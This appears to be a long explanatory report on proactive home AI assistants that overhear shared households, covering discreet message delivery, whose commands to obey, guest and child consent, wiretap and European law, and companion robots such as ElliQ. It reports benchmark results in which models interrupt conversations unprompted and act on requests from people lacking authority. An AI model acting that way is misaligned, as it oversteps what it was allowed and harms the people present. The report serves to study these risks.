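Both benchmarks use direct questions, and the way an assistant refuses one can reveal the secret. If the speaker tells Nell that it isn't allowed to discuss this parcel, she will guess that it is for her. She would learn nothing from a refusal if the speaker never discussed parcels aloud with anyone. An assistant that speaks out of turn creates further risks. Xiong and colleagues cut some conversations short while people were still talking to each other, and Gemini 3.1 Pro responded anyway in 22% of the English cases. All but one of the open models did so in at least 66%.

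A simpler safeguard is for the assistant to forget each conversation. Homebot starts a new voice session each time somebody uses the wake word and clears it when the exchange ends, so Petra can't find out from it what Ruth was talking about an hour earlier. But Homebot can still reveal something private when it reads out a scheduled reminder. Wang and colleagues also object to keeping people's histories strictly separate, because that defeats the purpose of a shared assistant. For example, Owen should be able to ask for the shopping list that Ruth dictated.

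### Living with the other users

Much of the public debate about smart speakers concerns what companies learn, but people also worry about the people they live with. For *Amazon vs. My Brother* (2020), Yue Huang and colleagues interviewed 26 people in 21 households. According to LERSSE, the research group behind the study, participants worried mainly that housemates would access their personal information and that the wrong people would misuse the device. In a statement republished by Noticias de la Ciencia, senior author Konstantin Beznosov gave examples such as housemates ordering things online or accessing other people's reminders, calendars and contacts. Participants knew this could happen by accident, for example if a child redialed the last number and reached a parent's employer.

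Participants protected themselves with all-or-nothing strategies, which LERSSE interprets as a sign that they managed the risks poorly. They may have had little choice, however. *Contextualizing Interpersonal Data Sharing in Smart Homes* describes the sharing of smart-home data between people as all-or-nothing too. Beznosov himself wanted manufacturers to give users more technical support, according to UBC Engineering's *Hey Google, are my housemates using my smart speaker?*

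The person who sets up the device has the most influence over what it reveals. *Who's In Control?* (Geeng and Roesner, 2019) examined control in smart homes with several users. A later study, *We Just Use What They Give Us*, used a survey and interviews to compare "pilot users", who bring new functions into the home, with "passenger users", who don't. It found that smart homes reflect their pilots' values, which makes it harder for passengers to fit the devices into their lives. If Ruth chooses which messages the speaker reads out, she will probably think of her own appointments before Nell's searches.

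The families in Luria and colleagues' study mostly accepted that parents should have more access than children. Those aged 12 to 14 agreed, but older teenagers were more likely to want the same access as their parents. One teenager couldn't imagine a mother passing up the chance to read her child's web history. Several parents admitted they would look, though they would rather not be tempted. Luria and colleagues therefore suggest that limiting parents' access may be better than giving them everything they ask for. Parents and children gave their views in front of each other, so the teenagers may have wanted more privacy than they said.

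When the discussion turned to secrets, the families kept asking whom the agent worked for. One child thought that a personal agent "should be loyal to you" but didn't know what a family's agent should do. Luria and colleagues propose putting several agents in one device, one for each person. Having her own agent would give Nell some control over what happens to her searches. But the agents would share a loudspeaker, so Ruth would still hear what Nell's agent said.

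### Whom should the assistant obey?

People also disagree aloud while the assistant is listening. *Still Between Us?* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) studies third parties interrupting a request. For example, if one person asks whether to order the new pasta and another cuts in with "No, let's just get the usual", the assistant may treat both sentences as one person changing their mind.

Lee and colleagues accept that no single response is right for everyone, so they let users define their own rules. The rule they tested favours whoever made the request. The assistant should take an interruption into account if it helps that person, for instance by correcting a mistake or pointing out that the plan won't work, and otherwise ignore it.

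Five existing models followed this rule in 19–24% of 2,000 synthetic examples. A model that the researchers trained for the task followed it in 83%. On 100 recordings of real people, training raised that model's score from 17% to 60%. When the researchers instead told the untrained model in writing that several people were in the room and whether to use or ignore the second voice, its score rose only from 24% to 37%.

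The gap in quality is smaller than it appears from these figures. On a five-point scale of helpfulness, ChatGPT-4o-audio scored 4.06 and the trained model 4.16. The existing models had never been trained on the rule, so they could give a reasonable answer and still break it.

The trained model did learn to hear when the voice changes, which any such rule requires. Lee and colleagues tested this with exchanges in which a single voice spoke both parts. An earlier version of their model wrongly detected an interruption in 67% of these, because it relied on the words. After training on similar examples, the model made this error in 16%.

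At home, the rule could protect the wrong person. Suppose Nell asks the speaker to unlock the front door for a friend and Ruth calls out, "No, don't." Ruth's objection doesn't help Nell get what she wants, so the assistant would probably ignore it. Xiong and colleagues test models on whether the person asking has the authority to ask, which is closer to what a household needs. GPT Realtime 2.1 passed up to 86% of the English cases. But when the person in charge had expressed no view, open models went ahead in 29% of cases.

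A sensible household rule might let anyone present stop an action or a disclosure, but let only an authorized person start one. Nell could then keep the door locked but not open it. She could abuse the rule by stopping Ruth from turning the heating down, but for most requests a short delay does little harm.

### Four ways to be discreet

If the agent can't be sure who is listening, it can change how it delivers the message. Each method has a price.

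| Method | What the others learn | What it costs Ruth |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral wording, such as "Ruth, you have a reminder" | That there is something, and perhaps that it is private | She has to find out what it is |
| Sending the detail to her phone | Usually nothing | She may not see it in time |
| A whisper in an earpiece | That she is listening to something else | She has to wear it, and misses part of what Petra is saying |
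| Silence until she is alone | Nothing, if she really is alone | The message may come too late |

Neutral wording protects Ruth only if the speaker also uses it for harmless messages. Suppose 5 of her 100 reminders this month are sensitive. If the speaker is vague about those 5 and reads out the rest, Owen will know that every vague reminder is sensitive. If it is also vague about half of the other 95, the chance that a vague reminder is sensitive falls to 5 / (5 + 47.5), or about 10%. If it is vague about all of them, the chance is 5%, but the speaker then does little more than tell Ruth she has a reminder, and she has to look up 95 harmless ones.

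Asking for permission, as several participants in Miksik and colleagues' study suggested, has the same weakness. If the speaker asks Ruth whether she wants to hear a personal message and she answers "not now", Owen may well ask what it was.

A phone message is more discreet than a spoken one and technically simple to send. Homebot already works through the messaging service Telegram as well as by voice. But people use voice assistants partly because their hands are full or their phone is in another room. A phone lying face up on the table may also show the message to anyone sitting nearby.

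Earpieces keep the convenience of speech. LlamaPIE, a research prototype from 2025, gives its wearer short spoken hints during a conversation. Petra would hear nothing, but while talking about her marriage she would probably notice Ruth's attention drifting. The earpiece would also have to listen to Petra to time its hints.

The simplest method is for the agent to stay silent when others are present, and participants liked it when Miksik and colleagues' robot saved personal messages for later. But Miksik and colleagues also point out that important messages are often personal, so the agent would hold back many of the messages Ruth most needs. In a busy family, she may not be alone in the kitchen to hear them until bedtime.

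A reasonable default would depend on what the message is about instead of who is in the room. The speaker could announce facts about the home that concern everyone, such as smoke or an oven left on, and send anything about a particular person to that person's phone, including calendar entries, parcels, pay and searches. This would cover all four messages at breakfast without a camera or a voice profile. Ruth would lose some convenience when she is alone, though she could let the speaker announce the kinds of message she doesn't mind others hearing. The line isn't always clear, because facts about the home can also be facts about a person. If the speaker reports that the back door opened at twenty to two in the morning, Ruth learns when Nell came home.

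Messages that are private and urgent need a plan that the person they are for has approved in advance. If it were dangerous for Ruth to miss a dose of her medicine, the agent could alert her phone first, say only her name aloud if she hadn't responded after ten minutes, and mention the medicine aloud only if she still didn't respond.

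## Consent of guests, children and others within earshot

On Saturday evening, Petra tells Ruth why she has left her husband. An ordinary smart speaker discards what she says unless it mistakes something for its wake word. An agent that looks for chances to help has to do much more with her words, even though she isn't talking to it.

Some kinds of initiative, such as a warning about the oven, don't require following a conversation, and an agent can hold back a traffic report while people are talking without recognising any words. But to notice that Petra needs somewhere to live and offer to look for a flat, it has to transcribe the conversation, work out who said what, and infer what she wants. It also has to follow what people are saying to judge when to interrupt, for example to break into a chat about the weather but stay out of one about a divorce.

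### What an overhearing agent takes in

Zhu and Callison-Burch write that such agents get more than words from sound. A pause, hesitation or change of tone can suggest that somebody is confused. The agents may also tell speakers apart and use background noises to work out what is going on. Video adds people's gestures and actions.

People in the room can't see or hear much of what a voice assistant does. In the design that Zhu and Callison-Burch envision, the agent reasons in writing before it decides whether to act, and shows that text to nobody. It can also update its memory without making a suggestion. If a weekend guest mentioned that her marriage was over, the assistant could store that fact without saying anything during her stay.

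Letting people start the agent with a button doesn't fully avoid the problem. The useful part of the conversation may have passed by the time Ruth presses the button, so the device might need a rolling buffer, a short recording that it constantly overwrites. This would still intrude much less than a transcript of the whole evening.

Zhu and Callison-Burch recommend removing identifying details from stored data where possible, encrypting recordings, offering to process speech on the device, and telling everyone when the agent is recording. The first two safeguards protect Petra more from thieves than from people she knows, because Ruth would recognise the story even with the names removed. They also warn that investigators may be able to obtain recordings as evidence, and a lawyer for Petra's husband might also want to use them.

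Zhu and Callison-Burch describe consent among several people as an open problem in their survey. Most existing systems either record only if everyone agrees or record by default, on the assumption that anyone who objects will keep away. They want research on something in between, such as leaving out the speech of people who opt out.

Basu and Ranganathan (2026), in *Listening Alone, Understanding Together*, propose a compromise of this kind. Each person's assistant listens only to its owner and asks other people's assistants for any missing context. If Ruth said "I'll drive you there on Monday", her assistant could ask Petra's where "there" is. This wouldn't work if Petra had no such assistant. A shared speaker would also have to process some of Petra's speech to tell that it wasn't Ruth's. And Ruth's words can reveal what Petra said, for example if Ruth replies, "So he's keeping the house?"

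### What visitors know and want

Researchers have mostly studied bystanders through interviews and imagined situations, which are better at showing what visitors would like than what they do. In *Privacy perceptions and designs of bystanders in smart homes*, Yao, Basdeo and colleagues (2019) held focus groups and design sessions with 18 people, who discussed situations including a child playing with a smart toy at a friend's house and somebody installing an Amazon Echo in a flat shared with a spouse. Above all, participants wanted to control data collection by interacting directly with the device. Someone in Petra's position might therefore prefer pressing a button herself to asking Ruth to change a setting.

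Marky, Prange and colleagues (2020), in *You just can’t know about everything*, interviewed 21 young adults about visiting places with robot vacuum cleaners, smart fridges and automatic lights. Nineteen wanted to know what the devices collected. All 21 wanted to be asked before the devices shared sensitive data about them, even in a friend's home. Yet 20 would visit friends who owned such devices, even if the devices made them uncomfortable. Seven said they would behave differently around the devices, and one already visited a friend less often because of them.

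Although the participants had technical backgrounds, they found it hard to judge how much of a room a device covered and whether it was collecting personal data. Other visitors probably know less. The researchers left out voice assistants because earlier studies had covered them, so the exact numbers may not apply to a kitchen speaker. *Roles Matter!*, a later study of 30 people by Marky, Prange and colleagues, found that visitors understood data collection less well than residents did.

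For *Alexa, Are You Listening?*, Lau, Zimmerman and Schaub (2018) interviewed 17 smart speaker users, who also kept diaries, and 17 non-users. The users had few worries about privacy, but their explanations showed that they didn't fully understand the risks, and they rarely used the privacy controls. Some of the non-users distrusted the speaker companies. If one of them came to dinner at a user's home, she would be within range of a device she had decided not to buy.

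People also judge these devices differently when they imagine owning them. Frik, Zhan and colleagues, in *Who Cares?* (2025), asked 761 people in the United States to imagine being either the owner of a device or a bystander. The situations were a shared home, a night at a friend's house, an Airbnb stay and domestic work, and the device was a speaker, a camera or a door lock. The table shows some of the differences.

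| View | Owners | Bystanders |
|---|---|---|
| The owner may share bystanders' data | 44% | 25% |
| The data may be kept for a month | 64% | 53% |
| The data may be kept until the bystander asks for deletion | 49% | 39% |
| The data may be kept indefinitely | 10% | 5% |
| Bystanders need no privacy controls | 12% | 6% |

These gaps are modest, and the imagined role made no significant difference to how acceptable people found data sharing once Frik and colleagues controlled for other factors. The recipient and the purpose mattered most. On average, both groups accepted sharing to keep people safe in many situations, but rejected sharing for personalised recommendations in all of them. An agent that overhears Petra's plans and suggests a removal company is making that kind of recommendation.

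People were less accepting of sharing data from speakers than from cameras, and they were no more accepting when the owner had been open about the device. Telling Petra about the speaker is a courtesy, but these results suggest it wouldn't make her much happier about her speech being shared.

Frik and colleagues also asked, in an open-ended question, what controls bystanders should have. The most common suggestion was to tell bystanders about the device and what it collects (21%), followed by ways to opt out, such as muting or unplugging it (17%, and 24% for speakers). Only 6% mentioned asking for consent. People answering open-ended questions often leave out things they would agree with, so this figure doesn't necessarily conflict with the 21 visitors who all wanted to be asked. Fewer than 1% suggested that the device signal with a light or a sound, the method that makers of smart speakers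 rely on most.

### Why visitors may keep quiet

A visitor who objects to a voice assistant has to raise it with the host. Marky and colleagues describe the visitor's choices as staying away, having the device switched off at the risk of tension with the owner, or giving up some privacy. A guest who needs a bed for the weekend is in a poor position to complain about the kitchen speaker.

Cleaners and nannies have more to lose by objecting than guests do. Frik and colleagues cite research in which domestic workers avoided the subject because their employers had power over them, or because objecting might make their employers doubt their honesty. Nannies understood why parents wanted cameras but wished someone had at least told them.

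Despres, Ayala Constantino and colleagues, in *My Best Friend's Husband Sees and Knows Everything*, found that people in four countries were mostly more concerned about devices in their own homes than in other people's. This makes sense, since guests stay only briefly. It also suggests that the people with most reason to object are those who live with a device that someone else chose, as Owen and Nell do.

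### Wiretap law and the case against Amazon

American lawsuits over accidental recordings rely largely on wiretap laws. Federal law prohibits intentionally intercepting a private conversation but generally allows it if one of the people talking has consented. Some states, including Washington, Florida and Maryland, require everyone's consent.

If the smart speaker recorded Ruth and Petra talking, Amazon could argue under federal law that Ruth's consent was enough, because she was part of the conversation. It couldn't use that argument if Ruth was out and Petra was talking to Owen, unless Owen had consented too. Under Washington's law, Amazon would need Petra's consent in both cases.

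Kaeli Garner and others sued Amazon in Seattle in 2021, and their case has tested some of these questions. In 2022, Judge Robert Lasnik dismissed the wiretap claims of people who had registered their own devices, because they had consented to the recordings, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Alexa Privacy Suit's Registered User Wiretap Claims Axed* (2022). That left the claims of people who lived with a device that somebody else had registered.

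Under Amazon's terms, the person who registers a device accepts them for everyone who uses Alexa under the account. On 31 March 2026, in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order Granting in Part Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, Judge Lasnik rejected the argument that this bound the rest of the household. Using an appliance that someone else bought doesn't make a person a party to the contract, at least when the claim is about privacy rather than rights under that contract.

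Lasnik dismissed the claim of one plaintiff, Michael McNealy, holding that his wife had registered the first device on his behalf too. The couple had bought it together, he had let her act for him in anything to do with electronics, and he had asked her to set up certain functions. The claim of another plaintiff, Lorlie Tesoriero, survived because her husband had bought and installed their device and there was no sign that she had been involved in the purchase. By the same reasoning, Owen's position might depend on whether he had helped to choose the speaker, while Petra certainly had not helped to choose it.

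Tesoriero had used Alexa regularly and had created a voice profile to help it with her accent. Amazon argued that she had therefore accepted being recorded. Lasnik agreed with respect to her commands, because a device can't carry them out without recording them. But he said this acceptance didn't cover conversations that Alexa recorded after a false wake, when she wasn't using any technology. He also said that Amazon's policies being on the internet didn't prove she knew about such recordings.

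The outcome changed from the day she sued. Lasnik held that under Washington law she had implicitly consented to any later recordings, because by then she clearly knew about false wakes and went on living with the device and using it. This rule is harsh for a resident. Once she understood the risk, she could only accept it, persuade her husband to remove the device, or move out. The rule also means that a clear warning to visitors may protect Amazon at least as much as it protects them.

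The lawsuit concerns small amounts of speech. The plaintiffs cited evidence of one to three false wakes per device per month, averaged over the years since Alexa's launch. At three a month and ten seconds each, that is half a minute of speech a month. If people talk for two hours a day in Ruth's kitchen, an overhearing agent would process about 60 hours of conversation a month.

An overhearing agent would probably also weaken Amazon's defence. Amazon argued that it hadn't intercepted anything intentionally, and Lasnik left that question for trial. A company whose product listens to conversations by design could hardly make the same argument. As with false wakes, people would be speaking to each other and not to the device, which is what mattered to Lasnik. He has not ruled on such a product, however, and a company could try to get everyone's consent first.

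Nobody has yet decided whether Amazon broke the wiretap laws. Lasnik let Tesoriero and two others, from Florida and Maryland, continue their claims about false wakes. He had already refused to let them sue on behalf of everyone in their position, because the court would have to examine separately what each person knew and accepted. That makes legal sense, but few guests would sue on their own over a ten-second recording.

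Judge Lasnik dismissed the consumer protection claim that Amazon had deceived its customers, partly because Amazon had disclosed false wakes and partly because the plaintiffs gave no evidence that they had read the documents they called misleading. According to Law360's *Garner et al v. Amazon.com Inc et al*, Alexa users asked him to reinstate the claim in April 2026, and Amazon opposed this in May.

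### Settlements that left the question open

Apple and Google settled similar lawsuits. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that Google had agreed to pay $68 million to people who accused it of recording private conversations after false accepts and using them for advertising. Google denied wrongdoing. Apple had agreed in December 2024 to pay $95 million.

A judge gave final approval to Google's settlement in October 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Google's $68m Assistant privacy settlement wins final court approval*). The lawyers receive $22.7 million, and 1.49 million claimants share most of the rest, roughly $30 each on average. To approve a settlement, a judge decides whether its terms are fair to the people it covers, not whether the company broke the law, so Petra can learn very little about her rights from these payments. Apple's settlement was open only to people who had owned or bought one of its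 devices, so a guest who had never had one couldn't claim for what somebody else's HomePod recorded.

A separate case in Illinois concerns voiceprints, the stored data behind voice profiles. State law requires companies to get written consent before collecting them. A federal judge has allowed the case to go ahead on behalf of 1.2 million Alexa users, according to Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire Episode 128* (2025). It covers people for whom Amazon created a voiceprint through its Voice ID feature. The case was still unsettled in early October 2026, with mediation planned for the 29th, according to an update to Levine's *Amazon Alexa Voice ID BIPA Lawsuit* (2025). An agent that checks by voice who is in the room also has to analyse the voices of guests like Petra, who has not given written consent.

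### Children

Under American law, online services that are aimed at children under 13, or whose operators know that a user is under 13, generally need a parent's permission to collect the child's personal information, including voice recordings.

In 2023 the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection regulator, and the Justice Department accused Amazon of breaking these rules with Alexa by storing children's recordings indefinitely and keeping some data, such as transcripts, after parents asked for it to be deleted. Amazon denied breaking the law but agreed to pay $25 million, delete the data of inactive child accounts, and stop improving its products with data that customers had asked it to delete. A court approved the agreement, which made it binding, but no judge ruled on whether the accusations were true.

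The case dealt mainly with keeping and deleting recordings of children whose families used Alexa, so it offers less guidance on children who are only visiting. If Petra had brought an eight-year-old son, Ruth couldn't give permission for him, because she isn't his parent. Petra could, but only if somebody asked her. An agent would also have to estimate from his voice that he was under 13 to determine that it needed to ask, and by then it would already have processed his speech.

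At fifteen, Nell is too old for these rules, but she didn't choose the speaker, can't move out, and would have to ask her mother to change its settings. Over several years, an agent that follows conversations could learn about her friends, health and opinions. A sensible minimum would be to let her switch off overhearing whenever she is in the room, without explaining why.

### Europe and the household exemption

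European data protection law gives rights to everyone whose data a company processes, whether or not they are customers. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national privacy regulators, distinguishes three groups with these rights in its July 2021 guidelines on voice assistants: registered users, people who use a device without registering, and people it records by accident. If a company discovers that its assistant has recorded somebody by accident, it should check whether it has a legal basis for using the recording and delete it if not.

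The law exempts people who handle data for purely personal or household purposes, so Ruth can probably keep a speaker in her kitchen without sending Petra a privacy notice. But the exemption doesn't cover companies that provide the means for such activities, so Amazon can't rely on it. Nor is Petra a party to Amazon's contract with Ruth.

The exemption has limits for owners too. In 2014 the European Court of Justice held that it did not cover a home security camera that also filmed the street. If Ruth let the spare room to paying guests or used the speaker to check on a cleaner, she might also lose the exemption, because neither purpose is purely domestic.

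Using a voice to identify somebody generally requires explicit consent. In its guidelines on voice assistants, the European Data Protection Board recommends that an assistant do this only when a user starts it, instead of constantly analysing every voice it hears. Following that recommendation would make it hard for an agent to check by voice who is present before it speaks unprompted. The guidelines aren't binding, but they show how regulators are likely to interpret the law. They predate assistants built on large language models, so they deal mostly with wake words and accidental recordings, and much less with agents that follow a whole conversation.

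### Agreement by the owner

Makers mostly leave consent to the person who sets up the device. *Interdependent Privacy in Smart Homes* (2025) examined the policies of major brands and found that those that mentioned bystanders at all usually did so in obscure disclaimers that tried to make the owner responsible for bystanders' privacy. It also found almost no practical help for owners who wanted to take that responsibility seriously. *Investigating Bystander Privacy in Chinese Smart Home Apps* (2026) describes a similar neglect of bystanders across all types of device.

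Ruth can decide for herself, but she has no authority to give up Petra's privacy. She may not know what she would be agreeing to, since nobody can predict what her guests will talk about. She also has an interest in agreeing, because she gets the help while Petra carries much of the risk.

An owner's agreement would mean more if the company explained what she had to tell visitors and gave her an easy way to protect them. *Investigating Bystander Privacy in Chinese Smart Home Apps* recommends telling owners about this responsibility when they create an account, and suggests reminding them to delete visitors' data after a gathering.

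### A light or an announcement

A light can show that a device is recording, but for an agent that always listens, the light would always be on. People would probably stop noticing it within a day. A light that came on only when the agent stored something or sent it out of the house would be more informative, though Petra would still find out too late.

Marky and colleagues cite an experiment in which lights combined with a beep worked best for helping people find hidden devices. But Petra may well know there is a speaker on the counter without knowing that it follows conversations. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026), a review of how assistants affect people other than their users, lists proposals for telling bystanders how long a device keeps their data and whether it processes the data locally.

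A spoken announcement could explain this when somebody arrives. But Petra would hear it on the doorstep with her host beside her, and would probably say she didn't mind. An announcement at every visit would also become tiresome. One person Marky and colleagues interviewed predicted that so many warnings would make people stop caring.

It would be better for Ruth to mention it herself before Petra arrives and offer to turn the overhearing off. Petra could then accept without having to criticise anything.

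### A guest mode

A guest mode could make this offer easy to keep. It would turn off overhearing and voice recognition and stop the agent from adding to its memory, but leave the wake word, timers and smoke alerts working. Anyone in the room should be able to start it by voice, but only a resident should be able to end it. The agent should also show clearly when guest mode is on, so Petra can see if Ruth has forgotten or changed her mind.

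Starting the mode automatically is harder. To detect a stranger, the agent would have to analyse the voices or faces that the mode is supposed to protect. It could use Ruth's calendar instead, but that would miss a neighbour who drops in. Overhearing could also be off by default and, once turned on, switch off after an hour or two, so that guests would be protected even if someone forgot the setting.

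Deleting the data afterwards is a weaker protection. To find Petra's words in a weekend of recordings, the company would have to recognise her voice, or Ruth would have to listen to the recordings. Deletion also can't undo a suggestion the agent has already made, or make Ruth forget it.

### The mute button

An Echo has a button that disconnects its microphones and turns on a red light. The button comes closest to what Yao and colleagues' participants wanted, because a bystander can press it without a password and see that it has worked. They don't have to trust the software to identify who is speaking.

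However, the button turns the microphones off entirely, so Owen can't set a timer with his hands covered in flour, and the speaker can't listen for a smoke alarm. Somebody will soon turn them back on, possibly without telling Petra. Lau and colleagues found that even owners rarely used the privacy controls, and a guest has to reach across her host's counter to use them. Petra might feel more comfortable pressing a separate button that stopped only the overhearing, because the timer and smoke alarm detection would still work.

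### Keeping the sound at home

Processing speech on the device keeps it away from the company and its staff. Amazon used to offer a partial version of this on three Echo models in the United States. The device turned the request into text and sent Amazon the text instead of the recording. Amazon withdrew the option on 28 March 2025, saying that it was adding generative AI features to Alexa that relied on the processing power of its servers.

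This is a plausible reason for the more demanding features, since the largest language models don't fit on a kitchen speaker, but it is less convincing for switching on a lamp. In *On-Device LLMs for Home Assistant*, Birkmose, Reece and colleagues (2025) trained a language model with half a billion parameters to turn typed requests into commands for household devices. Running on an ordinary processor with 8 gigabytes of memory, the model got almost 99% of artificial test requests right, and 84% of 81 requests written by people.

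The system took five to six seconds per request, which is slow for switching on a light, even though it didn't have to recognise speech. A maker with better chips could presumably improve on that. Amazon could have processed simple commands on the device and asked before sending anything else, though running two systems would have cost more.

Following a dinner conversation is much harder than turning a sentence into a command, so it may be longer before devices can do it locally. Even perfect local processing would solve only part of the problem. If the agent in Ruth's kitchen inferred that Petra was afraid of her husband and mentioned it to Ruth, keeping that inference inside the house would not help Petra.

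### Does coming in mean agreeing?

Some people would say that visitors accept a home's devices by entering it. Hosts set the terms in their own homes, and guests already put up with dogs, cigarette smoke and relatives who repeat what they hear. Petra trusts Ruth with her story, with no guarantee that Ruth will keep it private. Nearly all participants in Marky and colleagues' study would keep visiting friends who have smart devices, and some were comfortable sharing data there because they trusted their friends. Making every dinner guest sign a consent form would also be absurd.

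A guest can't see whether a speaker is waiting for its wake word or following the conversation, and a software update could change this between two visits. A dog, by contrast, is visible, so a guest can decide to leave. Few visitors could say what a company will do with a recording or how long it will keep it, though they know roughly what a gossiping relative can do with a story.

Refusing can also be hard. Petra would have to find somewhere else to sleep, and a cleaner might lose a job. If people keep coming because they have no good alternative, their presence is weak evidence that they agree. The argument that people consent by coming doesn't apply at all to Owen and Nell, who were living there before the speaker arrived.

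When a visitor enters a home, it is reasonable to assume that she accepts what she would expect there. By now, this probably includes a speaker that answers when people talk to it, and perhaps an occasional false wake. It doesn't yet include an agent that interprets everything people say. Visitors could come to expect such agents if they become common, but that wouldn't make them easier to refuse.

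The safest rule is to let the agent overhear people only when everyone in the room has agreed and anyone can stop it. One cautious guest could then deprive the whole family of some of the agent's help for a weekend. The agent could still warn them about the oven, remind Ruth about the bins and respond to a smoke alarm, since none of these depends on understanding what Petra says.

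## Companions that see, move and act

The speaker in Ruth's kitchen stays where she put it, and most models have no camera. Some newer companions can watch a room, turn towards people or drive from one room to another, and a few have hands. These devices can get someone's attention without speaking, but they can also detect things that nobody said aloud.

### On sale and still to come

The best-documented of these products is ElliQ, a tabletop robot for older people from the Israeli company Intuition Robotics. Its head, which looks like a small lamp, swivels towards people and lights up when it talks. It has a camera, microphones and a touch screen, but it can't leave the table. It went on sale in 2022, and users pay $250 to start and at least $40 a month, according to *Forget Gen Z* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

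Saslow reports in *To Stay in Her Home, She Let In an A.I. Robot* (2026) that a few thousand ElliQs have reached older Americans since 2023, mostly through charities and state health departments. New York announced more than 800 free robots in May 2022, at a cost of $1.4 million over two years, or about $1,750 each. It had not distributed all of them by September 2023, according to WAMC's *New York matches AI robots to isolated seniors* (2023).

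In 2021, Amazon introduced Astro, a camera-equipped companion robot on wheels. *Reimagining Resilience in Aging* lists fall detection, medication reminders and remote access for caregivers among its features. Amazon sold it by invitation only, for $1,599.99.

Humanoid robots for the home are newer still. The company 1X began taking orders for its NEO robot in October 2025, for $20,000 or a monthly fee, and planned the first deliveries for 2026. NEO is meant to do chores such as tidying up. When it can't do a chore on its own, a 1X employee can control it remotely.

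OpenAI's first device for the home is not on sale. In January 2026, OpenAI executive Chris Lehane said the company was on track to unveil a first device in the second half of the year, according to Axios' *OpenAI aims to debut first device in 2026* (2026). In a court filing the next month, OpenAI said it would not ship the device before the end of February 2027, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI's Jony Ive-Designed Device Delayed to 2027* (2026). Neither statement describes what the device does.

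The descriptions of OpenAI's first hardware device come from press reports based on unnamed sources. In July, Bloomberg reported that it would be a portable home speaker with a camera, a battery, no screen and possibly moving parts, according to Horne's *OpenAI's first hardware device sounds half-speaker, half-robot* (2026). It would learn about its owner from emails and other sources, and gradually come to anticipate the owner's needs. The moving parts are meant to make it seem alive, according to Constantin's *OpenAI’s first Jony Ive device is a screen-free speaker* (2026). In August, Bloomberg added that the speaker would be shaped like a doughnut and cost $300 to $400, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's mysterious ChatGPT device is a $300+ doughnut-shaped smart speaker* (2026).

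All of this could change before the launch. Apple has also asked a court for an injunction against OpenAI's hardware business in a lawsuit over trade secrets.

According to MacRumors' *Jony Ive's First OpenAI Device Will Be Smart Speaker With Camera* (2026), citing a report in The Information, the speaker would observe people and might, for example, suggest an early bedtime. That example is not encouraging, because people in the 2021 storyboard survey liked help with errands far more than comments on how they spent their evening.

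### How ElliQ picks its moments

Dor Skuler, a co-founder of ElliQ's maker, explained to visitors at a trade show in January 2026 how the robot decides whether to intervene, and Saslow described the method. The software uses what the robot observes and what it has learned about its owner's habits to estimate, on a scale from 0 to 100, how likely the owner is to respond. If the score is high, ElliQ may speak. If it is a little lower, ElliQ shifts on the table, pulses its light or shows something on its screen.

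The software chooses a subject only after that. It ranks a few dozen goals, such as getting its owner to drink enough fluids, sleep well or see other people. It then picks one and looks for a memory to start the conversation with, perhaps a stomach ache the owner mentioned earlier in the week.

Jarvis, the meeting agent, works in the opposite order, looking for a chance to speak only after finding a mistake or a missing fact. ElliQ's order suits someone who has heard no other voice all day, since even a joke can be welcome company. At Ruth's dinner table, the same order would make the agent look for something to say whenever people seemed ready to listen.

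The score also estimates whether people will respond, not whether they want to hear anything. When Jan Worrell, the 85-year-old in Saslow's article, first had an ElliQ, it offered her a joke and she answered, "No. But thank you." If the software counts that as a response, it may rate polite people as available even when they decline.

People can decline a conversation with ElliQ by staying silent. According to Intuition Robotics, after an unprompted remark ElliQ shows a ring of light and listens for a few seconds, then switches its microphones off if nobody answers. This is easier on people than a device that requires a yes or no, though ElliQ could still mistake speech from a television for an answer during those seconds.

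### What users said about loneliness

*ElliQ, an AI-Driven Social Robot to Alleviate Loneliness* (Broadbent, Loveys and colleagues, 2024) provides the main evidence on ElliQ. It covers 15 programmes that gave the robot to older people in the United States and Canada. Of 278 users approached for a survey, 173 answered. They had used the robot for at least 30 days, and for about seven months on average. Of these, 80% reported feeling less lonely in the robot's company, 74% rated their quality of life as better or very much better than before, and 56% credited the robot with helping them connect with other people.

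The people who answered had been more active users than the 105 who didn't. If none of those 105 had felt less lonely, the share who did would fall from 80% to about 50%. Even this worst case leaves out anyone who gave up within the first month. The robot also asked the questions itself, and people who thought of it as a friend may have been reluctant to tell it that it hadn't helped.

Skuler is one of the paper's authors. In an interview with Demaitre (2024), in *CoBot-I-7 scale study finds that Intuition Robotics’ ElliQ provides companionship*, Elizabeth Broadbent said the company had primarily run the study itself. The article mentions "randomized controls", but the paper describes no control group and calls for randomised trials.

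The missing control group matters more for the answers about quality of life than for those about loneliness. People can probably judge for themselves whether they feel less lonely with the robot in the room, but they can't easily tell why their quality of life has improved over seven months. Someone who was recently widowed when the robot arrived might have felt better by then anyway.

New York's Office for the Aging has reported an even more impressive figure, a 95% reduction in loneliness among 107 users, some of whom were also in the larger sample. This probably means that 95% of them said they felt less lonely, which would be a much weaker finding than a 95% fall in how lonely they were.

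Skuler told visitors at the trade show that users in New York and Washington State interacted with ElliQ 41 times a day on average. That figure includes both exchanges that users started and ones that ElliQ started, so it doesn't show how often people welcomed the robot speaking first. Broadbent and colleagues report that some users were surprised or annoyed when it spoke up several times a day, but don't say how many users. *Recommendations for designing conversational companion robots with older adults through foundation models* cites other studies in which people found such robots talkative, intrusive or patronising, or felt that the robots threatened their independence.

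Researchers have run at least one randomised trial. According to the registry entry for Baycrest's *Effects of a Proactive Social Robot for Older Adults in Reducing Loneliness*, people aged 70 or over who lived alone either received an ElliQ for eight weeks or waited eight weeks for one. The team planned to recruit 100 people and enrolled 54. The entry lists the trial as completed but gives no results.

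Even a clear success in that trial would show only that the whole package helps, including the games, music and video calls. To find out whether initiative itself helps, researchers would have to compare the usual ElliQ with one that spoke only when spoken to.

### One listener, or four

Suppose Ruth's mother, who lives alone, gets an ElliQ. If it speaks at three in the afternoon, it has one listener and no conversation to interrupt. It can mention her tablets without anyone else hearing. She may enjoy being asked how she slept even if the answer has no practical use.

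An unwanted remark does less harm in her home than in Ruth's, and almost any remark may do some good. By the earlier calculation, the agent can reasonably speak with much less confidence there. If Ruth moved the same robot to her kitchen without changing its settings, it would talk too much.

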